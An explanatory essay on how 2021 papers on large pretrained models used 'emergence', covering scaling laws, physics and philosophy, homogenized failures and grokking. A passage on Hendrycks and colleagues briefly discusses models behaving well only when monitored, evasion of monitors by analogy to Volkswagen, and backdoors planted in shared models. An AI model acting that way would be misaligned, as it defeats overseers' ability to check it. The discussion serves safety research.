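# Meanings of "emergence" in 2021 academic writing on large pretrained models

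## Pretrained models in 2021 and older meanings of emergence

Scientists and philosophers use "emergence" when a whole has properties that its parts lack, or that nobody could easily work out from the parts. The word gained new prominence in artificial intelligence in August 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than 100 authors (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues), used it as one of two words to sum up large pretrained models such as GPT-3. The other was "homogenization", the spread of the same methods and models across many applications. In the report, emergence meant, roughly, behaviour that training produces and that nobody built in by hand. Within a year, many researchers were using the word for abilities that small models lack and large ones have, often with a sudden jump in between. People have used both meanings in arguments about the risks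 of these models, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for the other.

### Pretraining and adaptation

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. It gives the network a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word), and changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The program repeats this over billions of words. Nobody needs to label the text, because the text already contains the correct next word.

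This first, general phase is pretraining. Researchers usually measure its success by the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. When a model predicts the next word, the loss at each position in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave that word a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 scores about 3.0. Lower scores are better. Some foundation models (the Stanford authors' name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) don't predict the next word. BERT fills in blanked-out words, and CLIP matches images with captions.

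A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. Getting it to do a particular job takes a further step, called adaptation, and by 2021 there were two main ways to do this. One was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled examples of the job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the usual number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it produces a new, specialised version of the model.

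The other way is to leave the parameters alone and write the task into the text that the model has to continue, the prompt. A short one might look like this:

> Translate English to French.
> bread = pain
> water = eau
> cheese =

The most likely continuation is "fromage". The model's parameters have not changed. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They distinguished prompts with no worked examples ("zero-shot"), with one ("one-shot"), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did poorly on other tests, including some of reading comprehension.

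Two details in the GPT-3 paper matter for the word "emergence". Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task on the spot or only recognises one from its pretraining, and they meant "in-context learning" to cover both. They also partly expected the ability, because an earlier and much smaller OpenAI model had shown a weak version of it, answering 4% of the questions in one test. They built GPT-3 to test whether the ability would grow strongly with scale (the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computation used in training), which they thought plausible.

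### Scaling laws

Part of their reason for expecting growth was a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured. They trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary, and recorded the loss of each. When data was plentiful, the loss L followed the number of parameters N closely:

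L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing them tenfold multiplies it by about 0.84. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar formulas for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computation (0.050). The shape of the network, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made very little difference.

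A formula of this kind is called a scaling law, though "law" is too strong a word. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, but they noted that it would have to flatten eventually because the loss cannot fall to zero. Theorists now usually add a floor to the formula for that reason. The fits also aren't universal, since their slopes differ between experimental set-ups, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats scaling laws as local empirical models.

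The formula predicts the average loss over all the text in a test set. Sums with three-digit numbers make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could go from getting nearly all of them wrong to getting nearly all of them right with hardly any change in the average. A smooth loss curve therefore neither rules out a jump in a particular ability nor provides evidence for one.

### How the Stanford report came about

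In March 2021, students, faculty and researchers at Stanford formed an informal community around models of this kind. Some worked on AI. Others wanted to apply the models in their own fields, such as medicine and law, or worried about how the models would affect society. They often did not understand one another when they discussed how the technology worked, how companies developed it, or how to think about its ethics. In the report, they tried to bring these subjects together. Bommasani and colleagues published it on 16 August 2021. By then the community had led to a new Stanford institution, the Center for Research on Foundation Models.

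Percy Liang, a computer scientist, conceived the overall framing and led the writing with Rishi Bommasani, but a different subset of the authors wrote and signed each of the report's 26 sections, which cover capabilities, applications, technology and society. According to a note in the introduction, not all the authors hold all the views in the report. A sentence from one section is therefore good evidence of what the people who signed that section thought, but much weaker evidence of what the other hundred thought. There is also little reason to expect that so many people, writing in parallel, all used a word as ambiguous as "emergence" in the same way.

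### What emergence meant before

The meaning of "emergence" was already unsettled before 2021. George Henry Lewes gave the word a philosophical sense in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002), and the rough meaning common to later uses is that something arises out of more basic things and yet is new, or irreducible, with respect to them. Most of the disagreement since has been over what "new" and "irreducible" require. Those who write about language models tend to refer to two physicists, Philip Anderson and John Hopfield. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the definitions of the 2020s back through both to Lewes.

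Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the world. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Through a quantum effect, the nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and should also flip in theory, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, yet handedness, which makes no sense as a lasting property of ammonia, is one of the first things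 a chemist needs to know about a sugar.

In that series the change is gradual and only the end result differs in kind. But Anderson also discussed phase transitions, abrupt changes of state such as the melting of ice, and pointed out that they become mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Readers can therefore find support in his article for either a gradual or an abrupt view of change. *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021), a reply to the Stanford report, is closer to the abrupt view. Anderson never uses the word "emergence" in the article. He was also wary of carrying his argument very far from physics, and allowed that there might be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple matter and the way it appears in living things and cultures.

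In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) applied the word "emergent" to neural networks. He asked whether computation could be a collective effect of many simple units, as magnetism is a collective effect of many atoms. Each neuron in his network is either on or off. At random moments, it adds up the signals from the neurons that are on, weighted by connection strength, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. Storing a pattern strengthens by one unit the connection between every two neurons that agree in it, and weakens by one unit the connection between every two that differ. Hopfield showed that every switch then lowers a quantity that behaves like the energy of a magnet, so the network must eventually settle into a stable state. If it stores few enough patterns, its stable states are mostly the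 stored patterns.

The result is a memory that can retrieve a whole item from part of it. Hopfield gave the example of retrieving a full reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier, with journal, volume and page number, from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". A network of N neurons can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall breaks down. In his simulations with 100 neurons, the network recalled 5 stored patterns almost perfectly. When it stored 15, it recalled about half with only a few errors, and the rest turned into quite different patterns.

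By an emergent ability, Hopfield meant one that belongs to the collection of neurons, since no single neuron contains the reference. He did not mean that the ability was surprising, because he chose the storage rule to make the patterns stable. He was contrasting the network with a computer, whose engineers plan large circuits piece by piece. In the network, the ability comes "from simple properties of many cells rather than circuitry".

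Philosophers had split emergence into a weak and a strong kind. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) called a property of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier, and a live cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off smaller patterns that move away across the grid. The rule and the five cells determine whether it will grow for ever, but as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out was to run the game. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insisted that the need for simulation has nothing to do with human limitations. An ideal calculator would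 get to step 1,103 much sooner than a person, but it would still have to go through the steps.

Strong emergence is a far bolder idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) defined a phenomenon as strongly emergent if the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. C. D. Broad had asked for much the same in 1925 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Chalmers thought there was exactly one clear case, consciousness. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain would still, it seems, be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau and Chalmers used the labels differently. Bedau reserved "strong" for wholes that exert an irreducible influence on their parts, a notion he found "uncomfortably like magic". Chalmers called a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is merely unexpected given the lower-level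 rules.

Neither strong emergence nor Bedau's weak emergence helps much to distinguish among the abilities of language models. Strong emergence does not apply, unless the question is about consciousness, because anyone who has the parameters and the prompt can calculate the model's next-word probabilities. Weak emergence would cover nearly everything a large network does, whether dull or alarming, because there is no general way to find out what the network will do with a prompt except to run it.

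A closer ancestor of the 2021 usage appears at the end of Chalmers's paper, in notes he wrote as a graduate student in 1990. There he tried out the idea that emergence is relative to design, so that it occurs when someone builds a system on certain principles and the system has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. His examples included neural networks, because people design them only at a low level. His counter-example was a conventional business program, where "you only get out what you put in". He noted that neural networks complicate the idea, because the people who build them *hope* that complex abilities will appear. An ability can therefore be absent from the design without being a surprise.

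Researchers still dispute how much of the physics applies to trained networks. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, read Anderson's "different" as a claim about description. On this reading, a fluid is emergent because it can be described by its pressure and flow instead of the positions of countless molecules, and the change need not be sudden. They add that molecules are simple and alike, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network individually to fit an enormous body of human writing. A complicated ability in such a network may owe more to that writing than to any spontaneous order, so they ask for evidence of a new and simpler organisation inside the network. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives this difference less weight and holds that the cooperation of simple units produces new abilities in networks much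 as it does in physics, chemistry and biology. The objection about training is a good one against arguing directly from ice or crystals to language models, but it is weaker against the comparison with Hopfield's network, whose memories also came from outside.

For pretrained models, then, the inherited meanings are too broad or too far from the case, and writers since 2021 have used the word in at least five narrower senses:

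- In the *induced sense*, an ability is emergent if training produced it and no designer wrote it in.
- In the *untargeted sense*, an ability is emergent if the model learned it although the training objective did not name the task.
- In the *unanticipated sense*, an ability is emergent if the developers did not foresee it.
- In the *scale sense*, a change is emergent if it is a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, whether it comes gradually or suddenly.
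- In the *abrupt sense*, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones suddenly have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

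## How the report argued from emergence to risk

Bommasani and colleagues made most of their case for worrying about emergence in a single paragraph of the introduction. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Foundation models get their power from emergent qualities and not from explicit construction.
2. They are therefore hard to understand, and they fail in unexpected ways.
3. Nobody can therefore be sure what they can do or what is wrong with them.
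4. Every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its flaws.
5. Building a great many applications on a few such models is therefore "risky business".

The report defined emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This is the induced sense, and the opening claim relies on nothing more, so it is hard to dispute. Nobody explicitly programmed GPT-3's ability to translate. But something nobody designed can still be easy to understand. Bommasani and colleagues traced emergence back to the machine learning of the 1990s and named logistic regression as a typical algorithm. When a lender fits a logistic regression with ten inputs to records of past loans, the algorithm sets the weights, but anyone can read them and work out exactly how a higher income would change an applicant's score. Similarly, nobody designed the scaling laws that relate parameters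 to loss, yet researchers can extrapolate them. Conversely, somebody designed the rule of the Game of Life, but people still have to run it to see what it does.

The step from "not designed" to "not predictable" therefore needs the further premise that people have no other way to find out what training has put into a model. An engineer who designs a part can use the design to predict what the part will do. Training provides no such design, so the argument works only if inspection, theory and testing can't replace it. In 2021 that was reasonable to believe. John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three co-authors, who wrote the report's section on interpretability (the study of what models do, and why and how they do it), knew of no general method for predicting whether a foundation model would have a given capability. But this was a limit of the available tools, which can improve, rather than part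 of what "emergent" means.

The untargeted sense leads to uncertainty more directly. The developers of a spam filter know what to test because they trained it to do one thing. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, but it also learned simple arithmetic and some computer programming. Its developers had no complete list of tasks to check, so they could not test for abilities they had not thought of. The failures in step 2 are also "unexpected", which introduces the unanticipated sense. It has to be shown case by case that a failure was a surprise.

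The claim about inheritance does not depend on any sense of "emergence", since a fault in a hand-written encryption library also passes to every program that uses it. Emergence could, however, make a fault harder to find before everybody depends on the system that contains it.

Later in the introduction, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "the suitability of a technology relying largely on emergent behavior" for widespread deployment was "unclear", but that caution and professional norms were clearly needed. In the induced sense of "emergent", this doubt would apply to every spam filter and to Google Search, which they said already depended on BERT. The doubt has more force in the scale sense, because nobody can test a small version of a model for a property that only the large version has. They noted that, thanks to scaling laws, researchers on academic budgets can learn a good deal from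 small models when a larger model is merely more accurate, but that in-context learning had appeared only in models of sufficient size.

### What sharing does to the risk

Suppose 100 companies each deploy an application, and each application has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If every company builds on its own model and the flaws arise independently, an average of 5 applications will have a serious flaw, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. The chance that more than 10 will have one is only about 1%.

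If all 100 companies build on the same model, and every application inherits its flaws in full, the average number of failures is still 5. But now there is a 95% chance that nothing fails and a 5% chance that all 100 applications fail together. The standard deviation is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8. Real cases should fall in between, because companies adapt the shared model in different ways. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between the flaws of any two applications would raise the standard deviation from 2.2 to about 7.2.

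Sharing doesn't change the average number of failures, so it makes things worse only where failures do more harm together than apart. A system and its backup are the obvious example. If each has a 5% chance of failing, both fail 0.25% of the time when their failures are independent, and 5% of the time, or 20 times as often, when they share every fault.

Sharing a model can also lower the expected number of failures. In their October 2021 blog post *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang called centralization a "double-edged sword". They said developers can concentrate their work on robustness and bias in a few models, which benefits every application. If that work cut the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of failures would drop from 5 to 1. The chance of all 100 failing at once would still be 1%, far higher than with independent models.

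The report links emergence to risk through uncertainty, but uncertainty alone adds less risk than this argument suggests. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the chance that everything fails with a shared model is still 5%, as before. With separate models, the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to about 4.5, so diversity loses some of its advantage. The link to emergence has to be a practical one, because developers who can't tell what training has produced are less likely to find the flaw and remove it before launch.

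### The argument about AI safety

Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the report's section on AI safety, the field that studies accidents and large-scale hazards from advanced AI. They acknowledged that 2021 models might be far from posing such risks. For about a decade, much of the field had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers usually worried that the reward would leave out something people care about, and that the program would find a harmful way to score highly.

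A language model that only predicts text has no such reward, but Tamkin and co-authors argued that goal-directed behaviour might still emerge in it. The training text contains a lot of writing by people pursuing goals, such as persuading a reader. In learning to predict that writing well, a model may acquire a general ability to reason and construct arguments, which a suitable prompt could then bring out. They also suggested that a robot that learns by imitating people in videos might try to knock out its operator if the videos included boxing matches.

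This is emergence in the untargeted sense, since the model is trained to predict or imitate, not to persuade or fight. It can hardly be emergence in the unanticipated sense, because Tamkin and co-authors anticipated it in print. The argument usefully describes a mechanism. It gives good reason to expect that a model can act in a goal-directed way when the context calls for it, but much less reason to expect that the model will have a goal of its own and keep it across contexts. For skills such as deception and strategic planning, Tamkin and co-authors pointed mainly to possible future training methods in which many agents would learn together in a rich simulated world.

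The report also gave three reasons why it is hard to forecast what these models can do. People can apply a general model in countless ways, so a list of current and planned uses won't cover them all. Capabilities also change unexpectedly as models grow, and the report's example was in-context learning. Even for one model and one use, the result depends on how the user words the request. GPT-3 became much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers, so a tester who left them out would have underestimated it. Nobody can try every prompt, so a failed test doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

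Only the argument about unexpected changes as models grow depends on emergence, in both the scale sense and the unanticipated sense. Steinhardt's reply to the report extended this argument. The problem with commas would remain even if every ability grew smoothly with model size.

Tamkin and co-authors then described two ways in which more advanced models might contribute to a catastrophe. One was a failure of robustness, in which a model helping to run weapons, critical infrastructure or a large part of the economy does something harmful when given unfamiliar data. If several critical functions, or a function and its failsafe, rely on the same model, a single weakness could disable them all. As in the earlier example of a system and its backup, this risk depends far more on sharing a model than on emergence.

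The report's other concern was misspecified goals. Recommender systems that maximise simple measures of engagement can contribute to polarisation and media addiction. Institutions might likewise use foundation models to maximise profit or GDP, because one model can adapt to the many smaller problems involved. This has little to do with emergence either, since people choose the wrong goal and the danger comes from how capably and opaquely the model optimises for it.

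### Same models, same outcomes?

Both the introduction and the safety section assume that applications built on the same model will tend to have the same failures. Blodgett and Madaio pointed out in a footnote to their October 2021 commentary, *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, that the report used "homogenization" in two senses. It meant models and methods becoming the same in the introduction, and outcomes for people becoming the same in the part on society.

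Blodgett and Madaio were concerned with outcomes. The report's education section had proposed training models on feedback from the programming forum Stack Overflow, lecture videos from online courses and the books in Project Gutenberg, which are largely in English. They expected such choices to spread one view of how to teach, and the dominant varieties of language, to every classroom that used the resulting model. This could happen even if the model worked exactly as its developers intended. This harm differs from a hidden flaw that breaks 100 applications, and it comes more from the choice of data than from unexpected behavior.

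In their October post, Bommasani and Liang thanked Blodgett and Madaio for the commentary but didn't address the two senses. They used "homogenization" for the reuse of the same few models. By calling those models "singular points of failure", they assumed that a shared model leads to shared failures.

A year later they tested that assumption. With three co-authors, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the sameness of outcomes its own name, "outcome homogenization", and a measure. They took the share of people whom every system fails, and divided it by the share that independent failures would produce, which is the product of the systems' error rates. In their worked example, two systems each get two out of four people wrong. Independence predicts that both will fail 25% of the people. If they fail the same two, the true share is 50%, and the ratio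 is 2. (For the system and backup with every fault in common, it would be 20.)

Their first experiments compared systems that all learned from the same people with systems that each learned from their own, equally large sample from the same source. The data came from 1,000 German credit contracts, a survey of 3.6 million people in the US and the records of 21,790 law students. The systems made two or three different predictions about each person. Those that had learned from the same people generally had the higher ratio. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1.

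The results for sharing a model were much less clear. The researchers used three methods to build systems that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities: training from scratch, fine-tuning CLIP, and probing, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it. They expected probing to give the most homogeneous outcomes and training from scratch the least, but the systems trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. The researchers guessed that these systems had learned the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protected the others from doing so.

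For text, they adapted RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to four classification tasks. Probing gave the most homogeneous results, as they had expected. But fine-tuning and a lighter method called BitFit were about equally homogeneous, even though BitFit leaves 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged and fine-tuning can change them all. The text experiments included no systems trained from scratch, so they can't show how homogeneous the results would be without a shared model.

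The introduction's claim that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw was therefore too strong. The flaws they inherit depend on the method of adaptation, and using a broad foundation model may even make failures less alike than training models separately on one narrow dataset. Later writers have sometimes missed this. For example, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the experiments to support the idea that widespread use of the same foundation model makes exclusion worse, without mentioning that the results for shared models were mixed.

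### Do different models fail differently?

The numerical example compares one shared model with 100 independent ones, but independent models may not be available. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems from competing companies, three at a time, on 11 datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. Improving one company's system did little to reduce these shared failures, because on average only about 10% of the gains came on cases that both of the others got wrong.

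Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause.

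Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. If every firm used the same model for the same job, it would be 75%, because they would all pick the same quarter. Using different models therefore reduces the share of applicants who get no interview, but by far less than independent choices would.

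How much of this agreement is suspicious depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed similar data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusting for differences in question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished because the adjustment counted the models' shared mistakes as evidence of hard questions. The correlation returned when they added models from other companies.

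When every system fails the same person, the reason hardly matters to that person, but it does affect which remedy would work. If systems fail together because some cases are hard for any model, spreading applications over more models won't help much, and the report's warning about building on only a few models is somewhat weaker.

The best field evidence comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the vendor's algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. However, in an earlier study that sent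 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

This is good evidence that using the same vendor can lead to the same outcomes, but it isn't evidence about foundation models. The vendor trained small classifiers on how applicants played a set of online games and reused each person's results for up to 330 days, so shared inputs may explain much of the effect.

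Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also question whether common outcomes in hiring are a harm at all. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many, because a firm that loses its favourite candidate hires the next on the list. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm is responsible for it. Their first argument works for jobs because one person's rejection is another's opening, but it doesn't apply to voice assistants or medical diagnoses, let alone to power grids and their failsafes, where a failure for one person creates no success for anybody else.

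## Emergence in other academic papers of 2021

In April 2021, four months before the Stanford report, a group led from Facebook AI Research described pretrained models in similar terms in the title of a paper, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021). The group trained networks on unlabeled photographs, and the networks still learned where the objects were. The group drew no conclusions about risk, but other researchers soon cited the result in an argument about safety.

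### Object outlines that nobody asked for

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, here 16 or 8 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its last layer gives the patches different weights when it summarizes the image. Researchers can map those weights to show which parts counted most.

Caron and colleagues trained two networks of the same design together, a student and a teacher. Both received crops of the same photograph. Training adjusted the student's parameters to make its output match the teacher's, while the teacher's parameters were a running average of the student's. The teacher received only large crops, but the student also received small ones, so it had to match the teacher's output for most of the scene even when given only a small part of it. The photographs had no labels, and the objective had no term for objects or outlines.

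"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" tested how well a network trained by the student-teacher method, without labels, had learned the outlines of objects. It compared the part of the network's attention map that held 60% of the weight with the objects' true outlines. The score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. The network scored 45.9%, about 24 points more than the same design with random parameters, which scored 22.0%. Training that design on labelled photographs raised the score by only about 5 points, to 27.3%.

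The network also gave similar photographs similar internal descriptions. To classify a new photograph, the researchers found the 20 stored photographs with the closest descriptions and combined their labels by vote. This gave the right answer 78.3% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test, with no further training. A simple classifier trained on top of a larger network reached 80.1%.

"Emerging" in that title mainly has the untargeted sense, because the group had designed neither the objective nor the network to find outlines. They also wrote of properties that "do not emerge with supervised ViTs, nor with convnets". (ViTs are vision transformers, and convnets are an older kind of image network.) That contrast is between ways of training and designing a network and has little to do with size, since with 8-pixel patches, a network of 21 million parameters got 78.3% in the look-up test and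 one of 85 million got 77.4%.

The properties weren't entirely spontaneous either. The look-up score depended on particular components of the training method, and leaving out the small crops cut it from 72.8% to 67.9% in one comparison. Convnets trained without labels also contain information about outlines, as Caron and colleagues acknowledged, though extracting it takes special methods. The usage has nevertheless lasted in computer vision. Scardecchia's 2025 survey of this method and its successor, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, still refers to "emergent properties".

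### A safety agenda for unexpected abilities

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) cited emergence as one reason engineers could not simply reuse the safety methods of ordinary software. They argued that people can read written instructions but not learned weights, that errors are hard to trace to one place, and that no short patch removes them all. They added that machine learning systems "frequently demonstrate properties of self-organizing systems such as spontaneously emergent capabilities".

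Hendrycks and colleagues compared neural networks to self-organizing systems, in which order arises from the interactions of the parts without anyone directing it, as in a flock of starlings. For evidence they cited the GPT-3 paper and a vision paper by Caron and colleagues. Both papers report abilities that the training objective did not name, but neither gives much support to the claim that such abilities emerge "spontaneously". OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to test whether in-context learning would grow with scale, and the vision paper does not discuss self-organization. Training also gives a network much more direction than a flock gets.

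"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" includes a passage on "emergent hazardous capabilities". It says that recent large models often have capabilities "that their designers do not initially realize", and that qualitatively new ones emerge as scale increases. This joins the unanticipated sense to the scale sense, which Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's four co-authors, set out at length in his reply to the Stanford report. The current wording appears to date from a June 2022 revision, so it is weaker evidence of how the paper used the word in September 2021.

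Their examples are quite different. Larger GPT-3 models could do arithmetic that smaller ones couldn't. Another network, trained long after it had memorized its examples, went from chance accuracy to perfect accuracy on new ones. After the release of a model that links images and text, users discovered that they got much better pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (software for making video games) to their requests.

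Only the arithmetic example involves model size. The second network stayed the same size and trained for longer, and in the picture example only the prompts changed. In each case, though, a developer who tested the model in the obvious way could miss an ability. That is enough for the argument, since it is hard to deploy a model safely without knowing what it can do. But the remedies differ, because extrapolating from smaller models might help developers foresee the arithmetic but would not have revealed the Unreal Engine trick, which takes a wide search over prompts to find.

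Hendrycks and colleagues proposed work of both kinds. They wanted large research groups to scan models for many possible abilities, including ones nobody had yet observed, and to keep extending a set of tests for dangerous ones, such as running malicious code. They also suggested predicting a model's abilities from its weights alone, which might reveal some that ordinary prompts miss. To check such methods, researchers could hide a known ability in a model and see whether the method detects it. Developers would then have to prevent or remove the dangerous abilities, and it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or only hidden. This programme is sensible under almost any meaning of "emergent".

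They had weaker support for their suggestion that a model might learn to behave well only under observation. One precedent was a population of digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored. The other was Volkswagen, which built cars that evaded emissions monitors. They used the Volkswagen case to show that there can be an incentive to cheat a monitor, and it does show that. But Volkswagen designed its cars to cheat, which is the opposite of an ability appearing without a designer.

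When they cited the Stanford report, they were making a different point. An attacker who plants a hidden "backdoor" in one model can reach all the models derived from it. This is a version of the report's claim about inherited flaws.

### Grokking, or ability that comes with time

The example of the long-trained network matches a result that OpenAI researchers first presented at a workshop in 2021. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave a small transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, equations of the form a ∘ b = c. Their main example was division modulo 97, which uses arithmetic where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. Leaving out division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to work out the other equations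 from the patterns in those it was given.

Power and colleagues trained a network on some equations and tested it on others. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorized nearly all the training equations, but it showed very little ability to solve the others until about step 100,000. It came close to perfect accuracy on those only near step 1 million. Power and colleagues called this "grokking" and did not describe it as emergence.

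The result resembles the abrupt sense of emergence, but with training time in place of model size. The rise looks sudden on a time axis marked in powers of ten, but it took up roughly the last nine-tenths of the training steps. To emphasize how late the improvement can begin, the researchers also left out weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small and that helped a great deal in their other tests.

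The delay also depended on the share of equations available for training in a related task, which was to combine rearrangements of five objects. When that share was around 25% to 30%, each percentage point less data lengthened the median time to success by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by between five and eight. With larger training sets, accuracy on the unseen equations stayed closer to accuracy on the training equations. For one complicated formula, the network only memorized the training equations in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

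Later experiments made grokking look more ordinary. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of a network's weights. Training error is low whenever the weights are large enough, but error on new examples is low only when their size falls within a middle range, so a network can memorize early and reach that range much later. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on equation tables like the original ones. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and could induce it in equation tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

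For arguments about risk, grokking supports the modest point that a test partway through training can miss an ability the finished model will have. It is not evidence about what happens when developers make a model larger.

### Risk arguments that hardly needed emergence

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, February 2021) summarized an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. Participants "found it remarkable that such capabilities emerge merely from scaling" the model and its training data. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and about 14 times as much training text. This is the scale sense of "emergence". One participant said the growth in capabilities felt like "a law of physics or thermodynamics" in its stability and predictability, and the paper does not suggest that it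 was erratic.

The workshop summary describes GPT-3's behaviour as impossible to anticipate fully, but only because people can give it any input they like. The participants therefore discussed who should have access to the model and how large numbers of outsiders could probe it for misuse. They also spent much of their time on disinformation, bias and jobs, where they worried mostly about what GPT-3 could already do.

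Alex Tamkin later co-wrote the safety section of the Stanford report, which added the point about capabilities changing unexpectedly as models grow. The earlier paper records what other people said at a workshop, so the addition doesn't necessarily mean that Tamkin's views changed.

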